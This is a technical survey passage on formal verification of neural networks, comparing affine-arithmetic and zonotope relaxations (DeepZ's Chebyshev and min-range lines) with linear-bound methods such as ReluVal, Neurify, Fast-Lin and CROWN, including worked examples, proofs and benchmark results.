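The min-range line gives the tighter interval for 1/x, but it assigns half of the uncertainty in 1/x to the new noise symbol, and this half cannot cancel against x in the next step. With the Chebyshev line, the x terms cancel completely and the second result is exact up to rounding. Interval arithmetic gives [2, 4].

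The same thing happens in longer computations. Rump and Kashiwagi expanded (x − 3)⁸ into its nine terms and evaluated them for x within 0.0001 of 4, where the true value is very close to 1. Plain intervals gave a range from −658 to 660, min-range lines gave [0.94, 1.06], and Chebyshev lines gave [0.98, 1.03]. In another test, which summed elementary functions on [0, 1], min-range lines did no better than plain intervals. They add that min-range lines sometimes give the tighter range, so neither choice is best in general.

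### The ReLU line in DeepZ

Singh and colleagues derive their line by comparing areas. Let the input of an unstable neuron have the range [l, u], and let λ be a slope between 0 and 1. We need two lines of slope λ, one below the ReLU and one above it. The highest line that stays below the ReLU is y = λx, which touches the graph at the kink. The lowest line that stays above it must lie on or above both ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and λ determines which end it touches.

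- For λ ≤ u/(u − l), it touches the right end, and its equation is y = λx + (1 − λ)u. The parallelogram between the lines has the area A₁ = (1 − λ)u(u − l).
- For λ ≥ u/(u − l), it touches the left end, and its equation is y = λ(x − l). The area is A₂ = −λl(u − l).

The first area shrinks as λ grows and the second increases, so the smallest parallelogram is the one that both families share:

λ = u/(u − l), with the output form λx̂ + μ + με, where μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

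Its area is −ul. For the range [−2, 2] this is 4, whereas the slopes 0 and 1 both give 8.

This is the Chebyshev line. Its slope, u/(u − l), is that of the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Rump and Kashiwagi state their formulas for twice differentiable functions, which excludes ReLU, but setting ξ = 0, where the kink is, gives q = Δ = μ. They also quote a general theorem that a line is the best approximation exactly when its largest error occurs at least three times with alternating signs. This line is therefore optimal, since it lies μ below the ReLU at l, μ above it at 0, and μ below it at u.

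The minimum-area criterion was not new either. In 2003 Stolfi and de Figueiredo wrote that the Chebyshev line gives the smallest-area parallelogram with vertical sides that encloses the graph. Singh and colleagues use neither "Chebyshev" nor "min-range", so the match is clear only from comparing the formulas. They may well have found the rule independently. They also considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of the area for each neuron, but rejected this because it required too much computation. That approach also could not treat neurons one at a time.

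Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) still use the rule for the ReLUs in their verifier, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adds one noise symbol for each unstable neuron to cover the error of a linear approximation.

### The sigmoid line and its flaw

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are S-shaped: steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. For such functions Singh and colleagues allow only approximations whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)], and look for the smallest parallelogram among these. The result is

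λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

with the offset and error given by the min-range formulas above. Rump and Kashiwagi have the same rule for tanh. So DeepZ uses the Chebyshev line for ReLU and the min-range line for S-shaped functions, and again the paper doesn't mention this.

For tanh on [−2, 2] with the input form 2ε₁, the min-range result is about 0.14ε₁ + 0.82ε₂, because the derivative at both ends is only 0.07. Its range, ±0.96, is exact, but 85% of the uncertainty is in ε₂, a new symbol unrelated to the input. A line with the slope of the chord gives 0.96ε₁ + 0.28ε₂. This form keeps most of the correlation with the input, but its range is ±1.25, although tanh never reaches 1.

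*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) proves that for S-shaped functions the parallelogram with the chord slope never has a larger area than DeepZ's, and in the example its area is about a third as large. The paper also makes the chord rule quick to compute. The largest errors can only occur at the two endpoints or where the derivative equals the chord slope m, so a program has to check at most four points. For tanh, the derivative equals m at ±tanh⁻¹(√(1 − m)).

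Rump and Kashiwagi had also used the chord slope for such functions, and pointed out that it need not be optimal when the graph bends both ways. For tanh on [−2, 2], the Chebyshev line has a slope of about 0.58 and an error of 0.20, compared with 0.28 for the chord slope. PyRAT uses the chord slope for the sigmoid, and *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses it for tanh.

On an unstable ReLU, the min-range rule produces a plain interval and loses all correlation with the input. The true output range is [0, u], so the lower line may not go below zero anywhere on [l, u]. It must also stay at or below the ReLU, which is zero from l to 0. The line must therefore be zero on all of [l, 0], so its slope λ is 0 and the output form is u/2 + (u/2)ε. Rump and Kashiwagi note that the ordinary interval is the only min-range choice whenever the input range contains an extremum of the function. Every unstable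 ReLU is such a case because it attains its minimum on all of [l, 0].

### Below zero, and the classical repair

In the example network, both pre-activations have the range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 1/2. The hidden neurons and the output become

h₁ = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₃,

h₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5ε₄,

y = 1 + x₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄.

The input x₂ cancels, as it should where y = 2x₁. The output range [−1, 3] proves y ≤ 3, but it is as wide as the interval result [0, 4] and includes negative values, although y is a sum of two ReLUs.

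The negative values come from the lower line, y = λx, which falls to λl at the left end of the range, so each hidden neuron's form goes down to −1. The upper bound is too high because the form treats ε₃ and ε₄ as independent. Along the edge x₁ = 1, where the true output is always 2, ε₃ = x₂ and ε₄ = −x₂. The two errors therefore cancel at every point, but the affine forms do not include this relation.

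Max-pooling, an operation in image networks that keeps the largest of several values, suffers from the same loss of information. One established conversion writes max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). The last two terms add up to b. But affine arithmetic gives their ReLUs separate noise symbols, so for b in [−2, 2] it returns b + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄, which has the range [−3, 3]. Lemesle and colleagues avoid this by writing max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b, which has only one ReLU to approximate.

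De Figueiredo and Stolfi proposed a remedy for impossible ranges, called "mixed IA/AA", in a 1997 monograph. The program stores an ordinary interval next to each affine form, updates both at every operation, and uses the intersection of the two ranges. Rump and Kashiwagi show why this is needed even for simple formulas. For x = 2 + ε₁, with the range [1, 3], the usual affine rule gives x² the range [−1, 9]. A program that then computes 1/x² must stop because it might divide by zero, whereas interval arithmetic gives [1/9, 1]. With the interval [1, 9] stored beside the form, the program only has to approximate the reciprocal by a line on [1, 9].

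INTLAB, Rump's software library for computations with guaranteed error bounds, works this way, and its affine results are never wider than the interval results. Stolfi's C library lacked this feature.

For the example network, the intersection of [−1, 3] and [0, 4] is [0, 3]. This reduces the excess width from 2 to 1 and requires one interval propagation, which takes little computation compared with the zonotope. The repair also helps in later layers. If another ReLU followed y, the affine form alone would make that neuron unstable and add a noise symbol, but the bound y ≥ 0 shows that the neuron is stable. However, the repair does not change the coefficients of the affine form, so it does not recover any correlation.

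PyRAT, a current network verifier, always runs intervals alongside its other domains and intersects the results after layers such as ReLU, where the interval step itself is exact. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), which proves verifiers correct by machine, likewise models DeepZ with two numerical bounds and a zonotope expression for each neuron.

PyRAT also offers a stronger version. It keeps DeepZ's line but adds the two constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x for each unstable neuron with input x and output h. Both are linear inequalities in the noise symbols. Finding the exact range of a form under such constraints is an optimization problem, but any choice of nonnegative multipliers gives a sound bound. Suppose we want the minimum of β + Σαⱼεⱼ, and the kth constraint is bₖ + ΣAₖⱼεⱼ ≥ 0. For any multipliers wₖ ≥ 0, the minimum is at least

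β − Σₖ wₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ wₖAₖⱼ|.

PyRAT improves the multipliers by gradient ascent and can stop at any time. In the example network, a multiplier of 1 on each of h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0 makes all terms cancel and gives y ≥ 0. The upper bound remains 3, so the constraints give no tighter bounds than the interval here. They can give tighter bounds in deeper networks, because they keep restricting the noise symbols in every later layer.

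### Slopes chosen for the property

Minimizing the area for each neuron does not always give the best bound on the output. Suppose both neurons of the example network have the same slope λ. For λ between 0 and 1/2, the output range is [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], which keeps width 4 but shifts from [0, 4] to [−1, 3] as the slope increases. To prove y ≥ 0 we need λ = 0, and to prove y ≤ 3 we need λ = 1/2. Steeper slopes widen the range to [−2λ, 6λ]. So the best line depends on what we want to prove, and no fixed rule that uses only l and u can always find it.

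Several verifiers therefore treat the slopes as parameters and tune them for each property. Every permitted slope gives a sound bound, so the only risk of a poor choice is failing to prove a property that holds. α-CROWN tunes the slopes of the lower lines of ReLUs. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham, 2024) extends the idea to the sigmoid, where the offset must change with the slope to keep the line tangent to the curve. The paper derives an explicit formula for the offset. A line of slope α touches the sigmoid at x = ±cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1), with the plus sign for upper bounds and the minus sign for lower bounds, and its offset is σ(x) − αx.

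Their method, α-sig, then adjusts all slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. After each step, it moves any slope outside its valid range to the nearest valid value. The program computes these ranges in advance because they differ between neurons: a tangent that bounds the sigmoid on one interval may cross it on a wider one. Unlike DeepZ, α-sig chooses the upper and lower lines separately, so they need not be parallel.

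### What DeepZ could prove, and where its benchmarks stand

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount and limited each run to ten minutes. DeepZ outperformed AI2 on a small MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons. On the same network, it was as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier that propagates linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times faster. Another verifier, based on duality, ran out of time on every image.

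The largest network was a convolutional one for MNIST with 88,500 hidden neurons, which was unusually large for the time. DeepZ proved 97% of the properties for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and took 133 seconds on average.

But the group had trained this network with a system based on DiffAI, which computes bounds of this kind during training and penalizes wide ones, so the network was unusually easy to verify. Even with such training, the results worsened quickly as the changes grew. On an MNIST network with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at 0.1, 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The running time rose from 5 to 17 seconds over that range, because larger changes make more neurons unstable. On a CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ proved 50% of the properties at 0.006.

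On one convolutional architecture at 0.1, DeepZ proved 82% of the properties for the sigmoid network and 33% for the tanh network. The loose min-range line may have contributed to this difference, since tanh is four times as steep as the sigmoid at zero and flattens out sooner. But the two networks also had different weights, so we can't determine the cause from this comparison.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Koller and colleagues checked a six-layer convolutional MNIST network on all 10,000 test images in about half an hour, using a single zonotope pass per image, and verified about 96% of them for changes of up to 0.1. This kind of quick check still verifies far fewer images on harder datasets. In the same experiments, no training method averaged more than 40% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 2/255, or more than 4% on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs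 in 200 classes, for changes of up to 1/255.

The annual competition has also replaced the practice of testing a verifier on its developers' own networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. They used standard file formats and hardware of equal cost, and had to choose their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test sets. PyRAT, which keeps DeepZ's line for ReLU, came third in 2023 and second in 2024. It also splits problems into smaller ones, so its rank is weak evidence about the line alone.

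### Training networks for small zonotopes

If a verifier's bounds are too loose for a network, another option is to change the network. Koller and colleagues call their version of this set-based training. At each step, they propagate a zonotope from the perturbed input to the output, where it has a center c and a coefficient matrix G. They then minimize

(1 − τ) · L(t, c) + (τ/r) · ‖G‖,

where L is an ordinary loss that compares the center with the correct label t, r is the size of the perturbation, and ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by the number of outputs. The first term rewards accuracy and the second a small output set. The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

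Earlier methods reduced the output set to its worst point and computed one gradient there. Here every coefficient of the output zonotope has its own gradient, which shrinks the set toward its center from all sides. The training algorithm propagates these gradients back through the layers. It must account for how each neuron's line depends on l and u, and therefore on the weights of all earlier layers.

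Koller and colleagues compared set-based training with three other methods. TRADES trains on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs chosen to cause errors. IBP penalizes wide interval bounds. SABR does the same for smaller boxes inside the permitted region. The table gives the percentage of unperturbed test images that the network classified correctly, then the percentage of test images that one zonotope pass could verify. Each figure is the average of the best three of five runs.

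| Dataset and pixel change | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 91.3 / 0 | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.0 / 0 | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.1 / 0 | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

The TRADES networks withstood the attacks in the experiment better than any of the others, but their zonotopes were too large to prove anything, which is why their results are zeros. Set-based training was more accurate than the two interval methods on every dataset. It verified the most images only on MNIST, where its lead over IBP is within the variation between runs, and it verified almost none on TinyImageNet. SABR is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its networks are meant for slower verifiers that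 split the problem into cases.

In a separate MNIST experiment, the group changed only how it computed the sets during training. Training with the chord-slope lines gave an average of 96.1% verified images, compared with 95.4% for intervals and 94.4% for DeepZ's rule for S-shaped functions. Unstable training seems to explain the low average for DeepZ's rule, since its results had a standard deviation of 2.6 points and its best run reached 96.0%.

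Training with zonotopes has since spread beyond image classifiers. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train and verify a network at the same time. The network represents a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes to represent ReLU exactly, so there is no line to choose. However, every neuron adds five noise symbols and three constraints, whereas DeepZ adds one noise symbol for each unstable neuron and none for stable ones.

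### Products and attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain attention layers that multiply two quantities which both depend on the input, so a line in one variable is not enough. The affine product rule from the previous section applies here, in the following general form. If x̂ = c + Σγᵢεᵢ and ŷ = d + Σδᵢεᵢ, the product is

cd + Σ(cδᵢ + dγᵢ)εᵢ + (Σ|γᵢ|)(Σ|δᵢ|)ε,

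where ε is new. The last coefficient assumes that both factors reach their extremes together. For random forms with ten shared symbols, Rump and Kashiwagi found it 7.5 times too large on average, although they saw little practical benefit in improving it, because the other terms usually dominate. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, built a verifier called DeepT on zonotope rules for these products and for softmax, the function that turns the products into weights that sum to 1. On average, DeepT proved robustness for perturbations 28 times larger than the best earlier method could handle. Stolfi's bibliography of affine arithmetic lists both Singh and colleagues and Bonaert and colleagues, and remarks of the second paper: "Uses AA, that they call zonotope."

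Shared noise symbols are especially valuable for softmax, because one weight can rise only if others fall. Intervals lose this relation and therefore much of the margin between two outputs. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves it by building softmax from functions of one variable and expressing all the results in the same symbols. DeepT seems to be a counterexample to the paper's statement that the literature had no sound treatment of softmax on sets.

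Products also arise when the weights are uncertain, as in analog circuits whose transistors differ slightly. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations*, Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues multiply each neuron's form by a factor 1 + αε and bound the nonlinear part by its worst case. They also measure the precision lost by approximating the ReLU. On a classifier of iris flowers with eight hidden neurons, zonotopes verified 59 of 75 inputs, and a method that splits every unstable ReLU into its two linear pieces verified 63.

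A transformer verifier from 2026 bounds products with planes instead of the affine rule. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the construction for x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y]:

l_y x + lₓy − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + lₓy − lₓu_y.

Each inequality follows from multiplying two nonnegative distances, such as x − lₓ and y − l_y. The two planes have different slopes in x, but a zonotope requires parallel planes, so a verifier that uses these two has to propagate the upper and lower bounds through the network separately.

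## Keeping separate upper and lower linear bounds

Verifiers that propagate upper and lower bounds separately give each neuron a lower and an upper affine bound, and they can also use different slopes for the two bounds on a ReLU. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], only the lower bound leaves a real choice of slope. The best upper bound is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), because any other line above the ReLU is at least as high everywhere on the range. Every line y = λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, but none is the best everywhere, because steeper lines are closer to the ReLU for positive x and further away for negative x.

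### Linear expressions in program analysis

Program analysis had most of the ingredients more than a decade before neural network verifiers did. Miné (2007), in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, a paper first presented in January 2006, bounds arithmetic expressions by interval affine forms:

[a₀, b₀] + [a₁, b₁]·V₁ + … + [aₙ, bₙ]·Vₙ.

The V's are the program's variables, not noise symbols. Miné calls the conversion to this form linearization. Linearization simplifies 3X − X to 2X, so for X in [a, b] the range is [2a, 2b] instead of [3a − b, 3b − a]. A product of two expressions is not linear, so the method replaces one factor with its range. A further step replaces each interval coefficient with its midpoint and moves the remainder into the constant term. For X in [−1, 1], this turns [1, 2]·X into 1.5X + [−0.5, 0.5], a pair of parallel linear bounds.

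Miné's second method, symbolic constant propagation, stores the expression last assigned to each variable and substitutes it when the variable appears again. In one example, a program computes an absolute value by setting Y to X, with X in [−10, 20], and then setting Y to −X if Y ≤ 0. Plain intervals give Y the range [−20, 20] because they do not connect the test on Y with the value of X. Substituting X for Y in the test shows that X is at most 0 whenever the program negates it, so the range becomes [0, 20].

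We can also write a ReLU as a program that branches, setting h to z if z > 0 and to 0 otherwise. Where the branches merge, Miné's method keeps a stored expression only if it is the same in both branches. For an unstable neuron the expressions differ, so the analysis keeps only the range [0, u].

*Weakly Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, Miné's 2004 doctoral thesis, already contained both methods. They became part of Astrée, an analyzer that helped prove the absence of run-time errors in flight-control software for the Airbus A340 and A380. On a program of 70,000 lines, they reduced Astrée's alarms, or reports of possible errors, from 391 to 0 and its running time from 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes. On a program of 9,500 lines, they removed none of the 8 alarms and nearly doubled the running time.

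Miné compares linearization with affine arithmetic and argues that only linearization can handle loops and merging branches, because it relates the program's variables directly. Goubault and Putot's group later overcame that objection by developing joins for affine forms. In the comparison, Miné does not mention that the constant intervals in his forms, unlike noise symbols, cannot cancel later.

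### ReluVal and Neurify

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, brought linear bounds to networks with a verifier called ReluVal. It stores two linear expressions in the inputs for each neuron and updates them layer by layer. If W⁺ contains the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, the rule is

upper = W⁺ · (previous upper) + W⁻ · (previous lower),

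lower = W⁺ · (previous lower) + W⁻ · (previous upper).

The bounds trade places under a negative weight because a neuron with a negative weight contributes most when its own value is smallest.

The paper's example is a steering network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. Its hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays below 20. Both neurons are stable, so ReluVal can subtract their expressions to get x + 2y, which has the range [6, 16].

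At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0. It also replaces the upper expression with its largest value, unless that expression is positive on the whole box. Wang and colleagues call this concretization, and it loses the same information as Miné's merge. In the example network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², both neurons become [0, 2] and the output range is [0, 4], the same as with plain intervals.

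In their experiments, symbolic intervals still removed about 86% of the overestimation of plain intervals. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, though it also splits the input box repeatedly. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that each of the two expressions corresponds to a star set (covered in an earlier section) whose free variables are the network's inputs.

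The same group soon replaced concretization by two sloped lines. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes Neurify, which bounds an unstable ReLU with input z by

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

If the lower and upper expressions for z differ, Neurify calculates l and u separately for each expression. The paper justifies its choice of lines on the grounds that they minimize the largest distance from the ReLU, which is −ul/(u − l) for both lines. This is the Chebyshev criterion again, applied to each side separately. For the range [−2, 2], the largest distance is 1, whereas concretization can be off by 2.

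Neurify reduced overestimation by 60% on average compared with ReluVal's symbolic intervals. On three MNIST networks, its output ranges were slightly less than half as wide as those of naive interval arithmetic. But Neurify's output range is not always contained in ReluVal's, because its lower linear bound falls below zero. On the example network, Neurify gives [−1, 3] and ReluVal gives [0, 4].

Propagating a pair of bounds forward has another weakness. Let h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and suppose the next layer computes ReLU(h + 3) and ReLU(h + 1). Both neurons are stable, and their difference is always 2. With s = x₁ + x₂, Neurify's lines place h between 0.5s and 0.5s + 1. The first neuron then lies between 0.5s + 3 and 0.5s + 4, and the second between 0.5s + 1 and 0.5s + 2, so these bounds only place their difference in [1, 3]. The input terms cancel, but the two errors add up even though both come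 from the same ReLU. Hansen's interval coefficients had the same problem.

The verifier VeriNet (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) avoids this with error-based symbolic interval propagation. It stores one linear expression per neuron, plus a matrix with a column for each relaxed neuron's error. In the example, h becomes 0.5s + e with e in [0, 1]. The term e appears in both later neurons and cancels when we subtract them, which gives exactly 2. Writing e as 0.5 + 0.5ε gives the affine form that DeepZ uses, which measures the error from the middle instead of from the lower line.

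### Back-substitution

Errors also cancel if we start from the output and work backwards. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, do this in their verifier Fast-Lin, with the same two lines as Neurify. To find an upper bound on an output y:

1. Write y as a linear expression in the neurons of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron by its upper line if its coefficient is positive and by its lower line if its coefficient is negative. Replace a stable neuron by its input z or by 0.
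3. Write each z in terms of the neurons one layer earlier, and collect the terms so that each neuron has a single coefficient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, and take the maximum over the input box.

For a lower bound, we swap the two lines in step 2 and take the minimum at the end. The sign rule is sound because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If h ≥ L and a < 0, then ah ≤ aL, so only the lower line of h can bound ah from above.

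Collecting the terms in step 3 lets them cancel. In the example with ReLU(h + 3) − ReLU(h + 1), the neuron h gets the coefficient 1 − 1 = 0 before we have to choose a line for it, and the result is exactly 2.

In the last step, the maximum of the final expression Ax + b over a box with center x₀ and radius ε in every coordinate is Ax₀ + b plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A. If the perturbation is bounded in another norm, such as Euclidean length, only the term with ε changes. Weng and colleagues give the general rule that for a perturbation with p-norm at most ε, this term is ε times the q-norm of A, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

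The lines in step 2 depend on the bounds l and u of every earlier neuron. Fast-Lin computes these bounds with the same algorithm, treating each neuron of the first layer as an output, then each neuron of the second, and so on.

By the end of 2018, four groups had arrived at these two parallel lines by different arguments. Neurify's developers minimized the largest distance, and DeepZ's minimized an area. Weng and colleagues chose the lines for computational efficiency. They also observed that Wong and Kolter's method, which starts from the dual of a linear program, gives the same procedure for a particular choice of dual variables.

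The reference lists give no sign that these groups got linear bounds from program analysis. The ReluVal paper cites de Figueiredo and Stolfi on affine arithmetic and several books on interval analysis, but not Miné. The Neurify paper cites one textbook on interval analysis, and the Fast-Lin paper cites no work on interval or affine arithmetic.

### Why parallel lines give the same interval as a zonotope

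Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ had the same precision as Fast-Lin. The two match because, with parallel upper and lower lines, back-substitution and zonotope propagation give the same output interval for any network, apart from rounding.

To prove this, let zᵣ be the input and hᵣ the output of hidden neuron r. The lines for an unstable neuron are

λᵣzᵣ ≤ hᵣ ≤ λᵣzᵣ + 2μᵣ, with λᵣ = u/(u − l) and μᵣ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

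For stable neurons, λᵣ is 1 or 0 and μᵣ is 0. We assume for now that both methods use the same l and u for every hidden neuron.

Suppose back-substitution reaches hᵣ with the coefficient aᵣ. Both lines have the slope λᵣ, so whichever one the sign rule selects, zᵣ receives the coefficient aᵣλᵣ. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same coefficients throughout, and only their constants differ. The upper line adds 2aᵣμᵣ and the lower line adds nothing, which gives

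y ≤ Ax + c + Σ 2μᵣ max(aᵣ, 0),

y ≥ Ax + c + Σ 2μᵣ min(aᵣ, 0).

The zonotope represents the same neuron as hᵣ = λᵣzᵣ + μᵣ + μᵣεᵣ. Forward propagation multiplies the term μᵣεᵣ by the same weights and slopes that back-substitution multiplied together to obtain aᵣ, only in the opposite order. The output form is therefore

y = Ax + c + Σ aᵣμᵣ + Σ aᵣμᵣεᵣ.

For each neuron, aᵣμᵣ + aᵣμᵣεᵣ has maximum aᵣμᵣ + |aᵣ|μᵣ = 2μᵣ max(aᵣ, 0) and minimum aᵣμᵣ − |aᵣ|μᵣ = 2μᵣ min(aᵣ, 0). Back-substitution gives the same constants, and Ax has the same range over the input box in both methods, so the intervals are equal.

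The assumption about l and u also holds. Both methods compute the first layer's bounds exactly, so they use the same lines there. By the argument above, they then compute the same bounds for the second layer, and so on through the network.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses a geometric argument to prove a closely related result, that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope is exactly the box that Wong and Kolter's method gives. This also links DeepZ to Fast-Lin, because Fast-Lin's procedure coincides with Wong and Kolter's.

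In the example network, both methods give [−1, 3]. The proof fails when the two lines have different slopes, because the sign rule then affects the coefficients as well as the constants. The upper and lower bounds become different functions of the inputs, so no single affine form can represent both.

### Choosing the lower line separately

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which lets each neuron have its own upper and lower lines and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. CROWN also covers tanh, the sigmoid and the arctangent, and can use quadratic bounds instead of lines. For a ReLU, its adaptive version keeps the chord as the upper line and picks a lower line of slope 0 or 1.

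*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same rule in DeepPoly, the DeepZ group's next verifier. DeepPoly stores a lower expression, an upper expression and an interval for each neuron, and computes the interval by back-substitution.

Comparing areas explains the rule. The region between the chord and the line y = λx over [l, u] has the area

(u − l) · (u − λ(u + l)) / 2.

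This area is linear in λ, so an extreme slope always gives the smallest area, with slope 1 best if u > −l and slope 0 best if u < −l. For the range [−1, 3], a lower line of slope 1 leaves an area of 2, one of slope 0 leaves 6, and one parallel to the upper line leaves 3. DeepZ's choice minimizes the area only among pairs of parallel lines.

In the example network each ReLU has the range [−2, 2], so the area is 4 for every slope and the rule has no preference. The output bounds, however, depend on the slope. The upper lines give

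y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

If both lower lines have slope α, then

y ≥ α(x₁ + x₂) + α(x₁ − x₂) = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

| Lower line | Output range | Proves y ≥ 0? | Proves y ≤ 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1/2, parallel to the upper line | [−1, 3] | No | Yes |
| Slope 0 | [0, 3] | Yes | Yes |
| Slope 1 | [−2, 3] | No | Yes |

With slope 0, a single pair of bounds proves both properties, whereas a zonotope needs a different slope for each. But intersecting DeepZ's result with plain intervals also gives [0, 3], so this example alone does not show that separate bounds are better. They help in deeper networks, where a better lower line improves the coefficients for every later layer, while the intersection leaves the coefficients unchanged.

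The best slope depends on the property being proved, as it does for DeepZ's lines. The network also satisfies y ≥ 2x₁, because a ReLU is never smaller than its input. To prove this, we need to show that y − 2x₁ is at least 0. The lower lines give the bound (2α − 2)x₁, whose minimum is −2(1 − α). Slope 1 makes this minimum 0, which proves the property, while slope 0 gives only −2.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore treats the slopes as variables. It computes the bound by back-substitution, differentiates it with respect to every slope, and adjusts the slopes to raise the lower bound. For y ≥ 0 the bound is −2α, with the derivative −2. Starting from α = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves to 0.3, then 0.1, and then to −0.1, which lies outside the permitted range and becomes 0. The bound has then improved from −1 to 0. The verifier can stop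 as soon as it has proved the property.

### The cost of the two designs

For a whole network, the two designs differ less in the computation they need than it might seem. Suppose a network has n₀ inputs and n neurons per layer, and we need bounds for all neurons in layer k.

At layer k, a zonotope has n₀ columns for the inputs and one for each unstable neuron in earlier layers. Multiplying the weight matrix by a column takes about n² multiplications, or fewer for columns added at the previous layer, because each of those has only one nonzero entry. Back-substitution starts with the n × n weight matrix of layer k and multiplies it by the matrices of all earlier layers. This takes n³ multiplications for each earlier hidden layer except the first, which takes n²n₀.

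If every neuron is unstable, the zonotope and plain back-substitution need almost the same number of multiplications. With fewer unstable neurons, the zonotope has fewer columns and so needs fewer multiplications, while back-substitution needs just as many. For the sixth layer of a network with 784 inputs and 200 neurons per layer, of which 20 are unstable, the zonotope needs about 35 million multiplications and back-substitution about 63 million. This is consistent with the experiments in which DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin at equal precision.

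Back-substitution takes much less computation when we need only one new bound. If the bounds of the six hidden layers are already available, bounding a single output from one side means multiplying a row vector by each weight matrix in turn. In the same network this takes about 0.36 million multiplications, roughly as many as evaluating the network on one input. A verifier that tunes slopes repeats this computation many times. It can keep the hidden-layer bounds fixed, or take more time and improve them too. With a zonotope, the verifier has to propagate all the columns again whenever an early slope changes.

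### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Tuning the slopes has a limit. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier relaxation by Ehlers, which restricts an unstable neuron with input z and output h by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three inequalities together describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. The first two imply each lower line h ≥ λz, and the third is the chord. So for given l and u, no choice of slopes can give a better output bound than all the triangles together. A linear program finds the best bound that the triangles allow, and the optimal slopes give exactly this bound.

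In the example network, the limit is [0, 3]. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both pre-activations are 1, and each triangle allows a ReLU output of 1.5. The sum is then 3, although the true output is 2, and tuning the slopes cannot exclude this point.

The Fast-Lin experiments indicate how much this limit reduces precision. For small MNIST networks, Weng and colleagues computed the largest pixel change that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images. They also ran Reluplex to find the exact value.

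| Network | Fast-Lin | Linear program | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.078 |
| 3 layers, 20 neurons each | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.068 |

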